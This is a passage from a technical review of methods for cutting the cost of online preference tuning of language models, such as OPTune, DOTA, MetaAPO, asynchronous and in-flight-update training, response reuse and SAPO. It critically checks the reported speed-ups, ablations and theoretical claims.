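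Chen and colleagues also asked eight student volunteers to compare answers to 50 prompts. The volunteers preferred OPTune at ρ = 0.7 in 24.07% of ratings and random selection in 14.81%, with ties in the rest. The comparison with full regeneration was nearly even, with OPTune preferred in 23.44% of ratings and full regeneration in 25.00%.

Chen and colleagues report 200 ratings for each comparison, but these percentages cannot come from 200 ratings because they are not multiples of half a percent. The smallest numbers that fit are 54 ratings against random selection and 64 against full regeneration. With 54 ratings, OPTune would have won 13 times, lost 8 times and tied 33 times. Two equally good models would produce a split between wins and losses at least that uneven about 38% of the time. The true number could be a multiple of 54, which would make the evidence stronger, but the study is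 too small to show that the ranking helps.

### The speed-up over a whole run

The speed-ups of 1.27 and 1.56 that Chen and colleagues report apply to a single round. According to the speed-up formula, a round takes 0.785 times as long as a full round at ρ = 0.7 and 0.641 times as long at ρ = 0.5.

These figures leave out round 0, in which the policy answers every prompt. A run with round 0 and three rounds at ρ = 0.7 takes 1 + 3 × 0.785 = 3.35 times as long as one full round, against 4 for full regeneration, so the whole run is 1.19 times faster. At ρ = 0.5, the total is 2.92 and the run is 1.37 times faster. Longer runs would come closer to the claimed figures.

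Stopping full regeneration one round early is a simpler way to save about the same amount of time. This shorter run takes as long as 3.00 full rounds, almost the same as OPTune at ρ = 0.5. A developer deciding whether to adopt OPTune should compare it with this run as well as with full regeneration over the same number of rounds.

### DOTA: sampling clusters of similar prompts

OPTune saves no training time, because the policy still trains on a pair for every prompt. DOTA, introduced in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), generates responses for only 30% of the prompts in each round and trains only on those.

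DOTA groups the prompts into clusters, each meant to contain prompts that produce similarly useful pairs. Similarly worded prompts may not do so, so the method starts with a warm-up before clustering. The policy answers a random 3% of the prompts, and the developer uses the resulting pairs to fine-tune an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The fine-tuning moves each prompt's numbers closer to those of its own preference pair and away from those of other pairs. K-means, a standard algorithm, then clusters all the prompts. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, Zhang and colleagues used 125 clusters.

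In each round, DOTA repeatedly picks a cluster, samples a few of its prompts and generates responses to them. The reward model chooses the better response in each pair, and DOTA computes the score

log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)

A positive score means that the policy was more likely to generate the rejected response than the chosen one. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the policy already computes these probabilities as it generates the responses.

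To pick the next cluster, DOTA uses a bandit rule, named after the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Always playing the machine with the best average so far could mean missing a better one. DOTA therefore adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried. With C clusters, N picks so far and n_j picks of cluster j, it selects the cluster with the highest value of

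average score of cluster j + C/(1 + N) · √( 2 ln N / (n_j + 1) )

Suppose there are 125 clusters and DOTA has made 125 picks. One cluster has an average score of 6.5 after four picks, and its bonus is 1.4. Another has an average of only 6.0 after one pick, but its bonus is 2.2, so DOTA picks it next. After 1,250 picks, a cluster with ten picks has a bonus of only about 0.1, so DOTA chooses clusters almost entirely by average score.

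Zhang and colleagues tested DOTA on three models with HH-RLHF prompts. They measured compute in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The objective average covers nine benchmarks with definite answers, including mathematics and coding. The open-ended average covers four sets of prompts, with a language model judging the responses. Less-is-More, an earlier method, generates responses for all the prompts, then trains on the most promising 30% of the pairs.

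| Model | Method | Cost (exaFLOPs) | Objective average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All prompts | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Less-is-More | 11.29 | 41.56 | 59.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | All prompts | 10.95 | 52.90 | 72.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | Less-is-More | 6.83 | 51.47 | 71.66 |
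| Qwen3-4B | Random 30% | 3.29 | 49.44 | 69.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | DOTA | 3.42 | 52.60 | 73.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All prompts | 6.31 | 45.79 | 73.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Less-is-More | 3.98 | 44.80 | 71.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Random 30% | 1.76 | 42.89 | 69.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DOTA | 1.88 | 45.57 | 72.93 |

DOTA cuts the cost by a factor of 3.2 to 3.4 with little or no loss in quality. The saving comes from using fewer prompts. Random selection saves slightly more, but DOTA scores about 3 to 5 points higher than random selection. This advantage is much larger than OPTune's, and it held when Zhang and colleagues used a weaker reward model and when they used three other language models as judges.

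Random selection does worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their random runs kept the old pairs and trained on all 48,000, while Zhang and colleagues' trained on only 30% as many pairs as the full run. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from less training rather than less generation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that generates responses to every prompt and then selects the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. On Llama-3-8B, this version reached 42.74 on the objective benchmarks and DOTA reached 42.79, so sampling from clusters seems to lose nothing compared with scoring every pair. Sampling equally from the same clusters gave 39.65, and always taking the highest-scoring cluster gave 40.87, so both the score and the bonus appear to matter.

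One of the ablations, which test DOTA with parts removed, is harder to trust. The results and costs for clustering without the warm-up match those for random selection on all three models (the results are 39.25, 49.44 and 42.89). Two different methods are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a point three times, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. A separate test on the open-ended tasks suggests that the warm-up adds 1.2 to 2.7 points.

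The threefold reduction is also in arithmetic operations, not in time. On Llama-3-8B, the version that generates all the responses but trains on only 30% uses 10.80 exaFLOPs, against 19.80 for full training. This implies that generation accounts for about 35% of the arithmetic in the full run, whereas it typically takes around 70% of the time. Because DOTA cuts generation and training by the same proportion, it could still reduce time by close to threefold. But it needs the responses from one cluster before it can select the next. If the batches are small, the GPUs lose much of the efficiency that comes from generating many responses at once.

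### Does a high DOTA score mean a large gradient?

Zhang and colleagues justify their score with a mathematical argument. They reason that a pair is valuable if it produces a large gradient, because the policy still has much to learn from it, and they argue that a higher score means a larger gradient.

The first part of the derivation is correct. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · ∇[ log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) ]

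where m is the number inside σ in the DPO loss. Just after a refresh, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m = 0 and σ(−m) = 0.5 for every pair. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives the same result. The size of the gradient then depends only on the last factor, which is the gradient of the score with its sign reversed.

The next step does not follow, because the value of a function does not determine its slope. Suppose a pair has a score of 10. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the score to −10 and changes the gradient's direction but not its size. Yet DOTA would rank these two pairs at opposite ends.

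The same is true in a toy model where the policy has only two possible responses, a and b, and one parameter θ, with π(a) = σ(θ). Then log π(a) − log π(b) = θ, which has a slope of 1 at every θ. If a is the chosen response and θ = −10, the pair has a score of 10, meaning that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, but its initial gradient is the same size as that of a pair with a score of 0.

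In real models, the size of the update depends on other things. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the first update is proportional to the difference between the two responses' features, so very different responses produce large updates. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that updates are stronger for a response to which the policy assigns low probability, whether chosen or rejected. DOTA's score reflects this only for the chosen response, because it rises when that response is unlikely but falls when the rejected one is.

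The score can't serve as a proxy for the DPO loss either, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. Just after a refresh, the loss is 0.693 for every pair, but the scores can vary widely.

Length also affects the score, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 give a score of −100 + 150 = 50, even though both have the same average log-probability per token. DOTA may therefore favor prompts where a much longer response received the higher reward. This could help with judges that favor long answers, but it would not easily explain the gains on mathematics and coding.

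None of this invalidates the measured results. The score may be useful because it finds prompts on which the policy's most natural answer is the worse one. If so, it is a rule of thumb that worked on three models and lacks the theoretical guarantee that Zhang and colleagues claim.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a measure with a sounder link to the gradient, called preference variance. It measures how much the preference probability varies across pairs of responses to a prompt, and it sets an upper limit on the size of the DPO gradient. A developer can therefore safely skip prompts with very low variance, although high variance does not guarantee a large gradient. Estimating the variance requires several responses per prompt, so this method reduces generation only if the estimates remain useful over many rounds.

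### MetaAPO: adding new responses to an existing dataset

Many developers already have a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use these pairs to decide which prompts need new responses. Their method, MetaAPO, computes the negative DPO loss, log σ(m), for each old pair. A low value means that the policy has not yet learned the preference. Calculating this value takes little compute because it requires no generation.

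A very small neural network turns this value into a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt, and the reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair. The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight w on the old one and 1 − w on the new one. If w = 0.3, the prompt has a 70% chance of getting new responses, and if it does, the new pair gets 70% of the weight in the loss. The policy does not train on prompts without new responses in that round.

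The small network learns from recent results every eight updates. It lowers w for the kind of old pair whose new counterpart has the higher log σ(m), and raises w when the old pair has the higher value. This shifts training weight towards pairs that the policy already fits better, whereas DOTA targets pairs that the policy gets wrong.

MetaAPO also needs a warm-up, which is ordinary DPO on the old pairs. Without it, the policy and the reference model would be identical, so every pair would have the same value (−0.693) and the network could not distinguish between prompts.

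Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 preference pairs. The table shows the Llama results, including runs in which they replaced one part of MetaAPO.

| Method | Prompts with new responses | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 100% | 39.98 | 38.0 |
| MetaAPO | 58.4% | 43.21 | 43.9 |
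| New responses for all prompts | 100% | 42.04 | 40.2 |
| Prompts below a fixed threshold | 53.3% | 42.92 | 40.7 |
| Random half of the prompts | 50.0% | 38.53 | 37.3 |
| Equal weights on old and new pairs | 67.1% | 37.70 | 39.2 |

MetaAPO did better than online DPO while generating only 58% as many new responses. Choosing prompts at random did clearly worse, although it also used somewhat fewer new responses. Choosing them with a simple threshold came within 0.3 points of MetaAPO on AlpacaEval and about 3 on Arena-Hard, so a developer could get part of the benefit without using the network to choose prompts. The weights in the loss mattered about as much as the choice of prompts. Setting them all to 0.5 lowered the AlpacaEval score by 5.5 points, even with more new responses.

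Yang and colleagues also measured elapsed time on eight H100 GPUs. MetaAPO took 186 minutes, 2.1 times as fast as online DPO, which took 395. The time spent generating and scoring responses fell from 337 minutes to 106, while training took about as long with both methods because each selected prompt contributes two pairs.

Generation time fell by more than the selection can explain. If time were proportional to the number of responses, generation would have taken 58% of 337 minutes, or 195, rather than 106. The whole run would then have taken about 275 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4. Yang and colleagues attribute the saving to selective sampling, but something else, such as shorter responses or a more efficient set-up, must have contributed.

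MetaAPO also provides some evidence against OPTune's practice of keeping old pairs for the prompts it skips. In runs with a different reward model, Yang and colleagues put the skipped pairs back into training, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 50.4 to 38.4. The uncorrected win rate barely changed, which suggests that the model's answers had become longer. The drop may be smaller for OPTune, because its old pairs come from earlier versions of the policy, while MetaAPO's come from other models. In both methods, though, the policy has already trained on the old pairs at least once.

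## Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training saves time without reducing the number of responses. Some GPUs generate the next batch of responses while others train the policy on the previous batch. In a synchronous run, each stage starts only after the other finishes.

### A timeline of three updates

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this with online DPO. In the table, version 0 is the policy at the start of the run, and each update produces the next version.

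| Period | Generating GPUs | Training GPUs | Staleness of the training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write batch 1 with version 0 | Idle | – |
| 1 | Write batch 2 with version 0 | Train on batch 1, producing version 1 | 0 updates |
| 2 | Write batch 3 with version 1 | Train on batch 2, producing version 2 | 1 update |
| 3 | Write batch 4 with version 2 | Train on batch 3, producing version 3 | 1 update |

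After each period, the training GPUs send the new weights to the generating GPUs and receive the finished responses. From the second update on, the responses are one update old, because the generating GPUs have to start on batch 2 before version 1 exists.

Suppose that each stage takes 20 seconds. A synchronous run needs 40 seconds per update, so three updates take 120 seconds. The asynchronous run completes them in four periods, or 80 seconds, and every further update takes only 20. In general, the time per update is

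synchronous: t_gen + t_train

asynchronous: max( t_gen, t_train )

Overlapping generation and training can make an update at most twice as fast, and only when both take equally long. If generation takes 10 seconds and training takes 30, an update takes 30 seconds instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.33 times. The generating GPUs are then idle two-thirds of the time. If generation is slower, the training GPUs are idle for part of the time instead.

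A developer can reduce the idle time by moving GPUs to the slower stage. In *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's ROLL Flash system, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with 40 GPUs and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, asynchronous training raised throughput by 25% over a synchronous run. With 24 for training and 16 for generation, the gain was 28% if responses could be at most one version old, and 64% if they could be up to two versions old. The looser limit helps because the generating GPUs can build up a small stock of responses, so training can continue while they finish an unusually long one. Allowing even older responses brought no further gain.

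Another option is to use idle training GPUs to make further updates on the same batch, and idle generating GPUs to produce more responses to each prompt.

### Timed runs on chat, summaries and mathematics

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training on three tasks. They used the same number of GPUs for both, so the faster runs also used fewer GPU-hours.

For chat, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 demonstrations written by people. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's choices between pairs of responses. During online DPO, one GPU generated responses and seven trained the policy. GPT-4o then judged the final models' answers against human-written ones.

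The experiments on summarizing Reddit posts used models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, again trained on scores from a reward model. The mathematics experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so this result does not concern preferences.

The paper describes the chat run as 38% faster and the GSM8K run as 68% faster, but calculates the two figures differently. In the main chat result, 38% is the share of time saved (142 minutes instead of 230). On GSM8K, 68% is the increase in speed, which is equivalent to saving 41% of the time. The table gives synchronous time divided by asynchronous time for both.

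| Run | Reward | Synchronous (minutes) | Asynchronous (minutes) | Speed-up | Quality (synchronous, asynchronous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, online DPO, main text | Preferences | 230 | 142 | 1.62 | 57.2%, 57.2% win rate |
| Chat, online DPO, appendix | Preferences | 213 | 154 | 1.38 | 57.2%, 57.2% win rate |
| Chat, PPO | Preferences | 507 | 446 | 1.14 | 53.0%, 52.6% win rate |
| GSM8K, online DPO | Correct answers | 218 | 129 | 1.69 | 52.2%, 52.6% correct |

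Quality was almost the same in every comparison. The two chat models trained with online DPO also wrote answers of similar length, and both did far better than the supervised model, which had a win rate of 31.8%. Responses that are one update old seem to do little harm here. (Online DPO also tolerated much older responses better than the other losses they tested.)

The speed of the chat run is less certain because the main text and the appendix give different times for what appears to be the same experiment. The lower of the two resulting speed-ups is more plausible. In the synchronous run, each update took 21 seconds of generation and 33 seconds of training. Perfect overlap would have reduced the total from 54 seconds to 33, a speed-up of 1.64, so the main text's figure of 1.62 would require almost perfect overlap. But Noukhovitch and colleagues report that training slowed to 39 seconds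 per update when both stages ran at once, which gives a speed-up of 1.38.

They suggest two reasons for the slowdown. Their program ran both stages from a single Python process, which can execute only one thread of Python code at a time. Sending the new weights to the generating GPU also interrupted training.

The GSM8K run came closer to the theoretical limit because its stages were better balanced, with generation taking 12.2 seconds and training 12.8. The synchronous run took 25.5 seconds per update and the asynchronous one 15.1, of which 2.2 were overhead.

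For summarization, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that the asynchronous 2.8-billion-parameter run was 25% faster than the synchronous one. That is a speed-up of either 1.25 or 1.33 times, depending on which of their two calculations they used. The asynchronous models matched the synchronous ones in both win rate and KL divergence.

### Writing four responses and training on two

In the 2.8-billion-parameter summarization run, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used this time to generate four responses to each prompt instead of two. The reward model scored all four, and the policy trained on the best and the worst.

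The gap in score between the chosen and rejected responses roughly doubled, and the policy learned faster. They halved the learning rate, trained for half as many updates, and reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run. (The paper's introduction says "∼250% faster", which would normally mean 3.5 times as fast.)

This variant saves time by halving the amount of training, which was the slower stage. The total number of responses stays the same, because there are twice as many per prompt but half as many updates. In a run where generation is the bottleneck, four responses per prompt would take twice as long to generate, which would cancel the time saved by halving the number of updates.

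Most of the speed-up also comes from halving the number of updates rather than from overlapping generation and training. Halving the updates gives nearly a factor of two, and the asynchronous set-up gives the remaining factor of about 1.3. A synchronous run could also use four responses, but it would gain less. If generating two responses takes 1 unit of time and training takes 2, a synchronous update takes 3 units. With four responses, it takes 4 units. Halving the number of updates would then make the synchronous run 1.5 times as fast, compared with 2 times for an asynchronous run.

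The drawback is a higher KL divergence at the same win rate, which may mean that the policy lost more of its earlier abilities or exploited more of the reward model's errors. The difference was smaller for larger models but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

### Where the gain comes from

The summarization runs don't isolate the effect of overlapping, because the synchronous runs generated text with a training library, while the asynchronous runs used the inference engine vLLM. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Noukhovitch and colleagues found vLLM 12 times as fast, a much larger difference than a speed-up of 1.25 or 1.33.

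The chat and GSM8K runs used vLLM for both the synchronous and asynchronous versions, but the synchronous baseline was still inefficient because it kept generation and training on separate GPUs. In the chat run, seven of the eight GPUs were idle during generation and the eighth during training. A better synchronous system would use all eight GPUs for each stage in turn. If the work divided perfectly and switching took no time, generation would take 21/8, or 2.6 seconds, and training 33 × 7/8, or 28.9 seconds. The total would be 31.5 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for the asynchronous run.

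Real systems fall short of this ideal. More GPUs cannot shorten the longest response by much, and switching takes time and memory. Still, the calculation shows that a speed-up over a baseline with idle GPUs may not hold against a well-built synchronous system. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform their set-up.

They argue for asynchronous training partly because it is easier to maintain. A synchronous system that shares GPUs has to combine a training library and an inference engine, both of which change quickly. Their example is NeMo-Aligner, an Nvidia library whose developers needed a month and a half to adopt a new version of the inference engine. The next version came out the same week. An asynchronous system can run the engine as a separate program, which makes it easier to update.

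Overlapping has a more lasting advantage when response lengths vary a lot. Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per update for a fixed number of GPUs. Let N be the number of responses, K the number of workers, μ_gen and μ_train the average generation and training times per response, L the longest generation time, and α the number of versions by which a response may be out of date. If the developer divides the workers optimally and uses each response once, the bounds are

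synchronous: (N/K) · ( μ_gen + μ_train ) + L

asynchronous: (N/K) · ( μ_gen + μ_train ) + L/(α + 1)

The first term is the same in both because dividing the GPUs between two stages doesn't reduce the total work. Only the wait for the longest response gets shorter.

Suppose that each worker handles 8 responses, which take an average of 10 seconds each to generate and 2 seconds each to train on, and that the longest response takes 60 seconds to generate. The synchronous bound is 96 + 60 = 156 seconds. With α = 2, the asynchronous bound is 96 + 20 = 116 seconds, so the synchronous bound is 1.3 times as long. With four times as many workers, each handles 2 responses, the bounds fall to 84 and 44 seconds, and the ratio rises to 1.9. Asynchronous training should therefore help most when a developer has many GPUs for a small batch.

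The measurements of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. At 128 GPUs, asynchronous training had 2.24 times the throughput of a simple synchronous system on a model with short but very uneven responses. Better scheduling also sped up the synchronous system. In one configuration, splitting the responses to one prompt across GPUs cut generation time from 149 to 81 seconds. Part of the advantage over a simple baseline is therefore available without any staleness.

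A developer who already generates in large batches has less idle time to recover, so the combined speed-up from large batches and from overlapping generation with training is less than the product of the two.

Overlapping generation with scoring causes no staleness. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on tasks without a single correct answer, a language model scored finished responses while the policy was still writing others. With this overlap, a training step took 449 seconds, and scoring by a model still added 43.5% overhead. The overlap helps when the judge is slow, but it would save almost no time with a reward model as fast as Chen and colleagues'.

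### Scaling up with LlamaRL

Using separate GPUs for generation and training also eases memory limits for larger models. Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) describes an asynchronous system for models with up to 405 billion parameters. A model of that size has to be split across many GPUs, which exchange data for every token. When the same GPUs also hold gradients and other data needed for training, each copy of the model has to be spread over more of them. GPUs used only for generation can hold a copy in a smaller group and produce more responses at once.

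The table shows the time per training step on 256 GPUs for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest.

| Model | Synchronous | First asynchronous configuration | Best asynchronous configuration | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 22.5 s | 12.2 s | 8.9 s | 2.5 |
| 70B | 82.3 s | 26.2 s | 20.7 s | 4.0 |
| 405B | 635.8 s | 240.8 s | 59.5 s | 10.7 |

Running two stages of fixed length at the same time can at most double the speed, so much of the gain must come from something else. For the 405B model, the first configuration was 2.6 times as fast as the baseline, but it also used groups of 32 GPUs instead of 64. The best configuration used groups of 8 for generation and stored the generating copy's weights as 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

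*LlamaRL* proves that its design can always be faster than a synchronous one, assuming that the synchronous system keeps generation and training in memory together and splits the model the same way for both. But HybridFlow, a synchronous system listed in the paper's overview of earlier work, can split the model differently for each. The factor of 10.7 therefore measures progress over an older design and overestimates what asynchrony contributes.

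The evidence on quality is also narrower than the evidence on speed. Meta compared final accuracy only for the 8B model, on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found the two methods about equal. The asynchronous runs used a correction that reweighted each token by how much its probability had changed since generation. Without it, training on more varied data was sometimes unstable. Online DPO has no such correction, so the stability of these runs may not carry over to it.

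### Changing the weights in the middle of a response

In the timeline above, the generating GPUs finish a batch before they receive new weights. With very long responses, they would spend much of that time finishing the last few. *PipelineRL* (2025) introduced a different schedule, in which the GPUs pause briefly when a new version of the model arrives, load its weights and continue the same responses. As soon as one response ends, they start another. The beginning of a long response may therefore come from a version several updates older than the one that generates its end.

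After a weight update, the key-value cache no longer matches the model, because the stored results for earlier tokens come from the old weights. The GPUs could recompute these results after every update, but this would lower throughput. *PipelineRL* also predicts a smaller advantage when GPUs are scarce, because each one then has enough responses to stay busy anyway, and when GPUs are so plentiful that the time needed to generate a single response limits the speed.

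Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared this schedule with an older one that writes a large batch and then makes k updates on it, which amounts to a refresh interval of k. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. To each run they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)^B )

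where R is the share of correct answers on held-out problems, C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the score that the run approaches with unlimited compute. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain.

In-flight updates reached a similar ceiling A with much less compute than the older schedule. Limiting staleness to four updates worked as well as limiting it to eight. Khatri and colleagues argue in an appendix that the new schedule also raises the ceiling, because its data stays closer to the current policy, but the evidence is weak. When they put the older schedule into their final recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02.

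In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used the method to train a model with 106 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and tool use. Of their 60 machines, 44 generated responses and 16 trained the model. A training step took about 1,500 seconds with in-flight updates and more than twice as long without them. They discarded any response generated using more than eight versions of the model. They don't report a synchronous run for comparison, so the project shows that the method works at this size but not whether, or by how much, it reduces quality.

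*MOLT* (2026) timed a full run of 12,000 updates on 16 GPUs with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Asynchronous training took 68.6 hours and synchronous training took 164.8, a speed-up of 2.4 times. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.80% with asynchronous training and 48.91% with synchronous training.

All these tests of in-flight updates used rewards that mostly depend on checkable answers. Online DPO could in principle use the method too, but the benefit would probably be smaller because a chat response of a few hundred tokens spans fewer updates than a mathematical argument of many thousands.

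### Stability and adoption

A short test may not reveal the danger of training on older responses. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval and the learning rate (the size of each update) on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used checkable rewards and no correction for stale data. The highest learning rate at which training stayed stable was roughly inversely proportional to the refresh interval, so doubling the interval meant roughly halving the learning rate. Smaller updates may offset some of the time saved.

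Lowering the learning rate did not always prevent collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A run can therefore improve for a long time and still fail, so Song and colleagues recommend testing the chosen settings over the full planned length. It is unclear whether online DPO follows the same rule, because its loss is different and Noukhovitch and colleagues used responses only one update old in their runs.

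Asynchronous training also needs memory for a second copy of the policy. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, the total is usually less than twice the memory needed for training alone, because the copy used for generation needs no optimizer data and can use fewer bits per weight.

Sources differ on how widely developers use the method. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) reviewed 16 open-source libraries and found that they had converged on separate groups of GPUs for generation and training, with a buffer of responses between them. However, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most large-scale training runs are still synchronous. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) likewise describes running all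 stages on the same GPUs as the mainstream approach in RLHF, and presents a way to speed it up. These accounts could all be right, since a library may support asynchronous training even if most of its users don't choose it.

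## Using each response for more than one update

Standard on-policy training discards responses after the updates of the round in which they were generated (*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, 2026). Training on each response twice halves the number of responses needed for the same number of updates, though the updates take as long as before. Halving generation time this way would make a run on Chen and colleagues' set-up 1.56 times as fast. Training on each response three times would make it 1.92 times as fast.

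The policy probably learns less from a response the second time than it would from a new one, although this calculation assumes it learns as much. With every update, the policy moves further from the model that wrote the response, so the response becomes less typical of what the policy would write now. The policy can also overfit, learning the details of particular responses instead of what makes a response better. A long refresh interval mainly causes the first problem, because the policy still trains on each response only once.

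Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, give an extreme example of overfitting. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch of mathematics data, then trained it on the rest of the dataset as usual. By the end, its mathematics performance had still not recovered.

### The importance ratio and clipping

PPO and GRPO correct for the policy's movement with the importance ratio, which is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it:

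r = π(token) / π_old(token)

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, and after a few updates the policy gives it a probability of 0.20. Then r = 0.20/0.10 = 2. The current policy would write this token about twice as often in the same place, so counting the stored token twice corrects for the difference.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy, because ratios multiply over a response. If each of 500 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and this one response could dominate the batch. PPO therefore uses a separate ratio for each token and limits its effect by clipping. It maximizes

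min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected, and the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

For the token with r = 2, if ε = 0.2 and the advantage is 1, the two terms are 2 and 1.2. PPO uses the smaller term, 1.2, which is constant, so its gradient is zero and further updates on this token stop raising its probability. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −2 and −1.2. PPO then uses −2, the unclipped term, and continues to lower the probability of a token that has become more likely by mistake.

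Clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that the first update on a batch starts at r = 1, where clipping has no effect. If that update is large, it can therefore move the policy far from the old one, and clipping cannot bring it back.

Online DPO uses neither the ratio nor clipping. Repeated updates on a pair weaken as its loss falls but never stop, because widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss.

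### One, two or three updates per batch

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies asynchronously with online DPO on their summarization task, making one, two or three updates on each batch. For policies with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates led to a higher win rate for the same number of responses. The researchers measured win rates with a larger reward model that was not used to score responses during training, so the improvement is less likely to come only from exploiting errors in the training reward model.

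However, more updates per response also led to a higher KL divergence at the same win rate across model sizes. In the same authors' PPO experiments, using older responses slowed learning but did not change the KL divergence at a given win rate. This suggests that the age of the responses does not fully explain the higher KL divergence from reuse, although the two experiments used different losses.

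Repeated updates on the same responses reduce the generation needed to reach a given win rate, but they add training to every round. Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend them for runs where the training GPUs would otherwise wait for new responses. If generation and training run one after another, the benefit is less certain. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, a second update on every batch would make a round 28% longer, so it would save time only if it reduced the number of rounds by more than 22%.

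### SAPO: training from a queue

A replay buffer stores responses so that the policy can train on them later. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) used one for preference tuning without a reward model in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*. Their method, SAPO, starts from a dataset of good responses and treats each as the chosen response. To make the rejected one, a language model rewrites a segment of up to 256 tokens from the middle of the chosen response and leaves the rest unchanged.

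The model that rewrites the segments is a running average of the policy. Every two updates, its weights move halfway towards the policy's. The new pairs enter a 2,000-pair queue, and the oldest drop out. For each update, SAPO samples pairs from the queue at random, favoring those it has used least. The running average is only about two updates behind the policy, so most of the staleness comes from the queue.

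Yin and colleagues trained on 7,600 conversations and compared SAPO with offline DPO and with SPIN, an earlier method that generates complete rejected responses for the whole dataset before each round. All the models in the table were trained with the DPO loss.

| Model | Method | Question answering (six tests) | IFEval (following instructions) | MT-Bench (conversation, 1–10) | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) |
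|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Offline DPO | 63.26 | 45.50 | 7.04 | 8.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Offline DPO | 63.63 | 35.33 | 7.18 | 5.41 |
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 |
| Mistral-7B | SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 |

SAPO has the best score in every comparison except AlpacaEval on Llama. On Mistral, part of the gain may come from correcting the starting model's extremely long answers. After offline DPO, the model's answers were still nearly three times as long as after SAPO.

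Yin and colleagues also tried training on responses from the current policy instead, using Llama and a different loss, ORPO. The instruction-following score fell from 50.39 to 36.73, while the conversation score rose slightly from 7.45 to 7.49. They attribute the drop to the instability of a policy that changes with every update. Because this version removed both the queue and the running average, it is unclear which of them matters.

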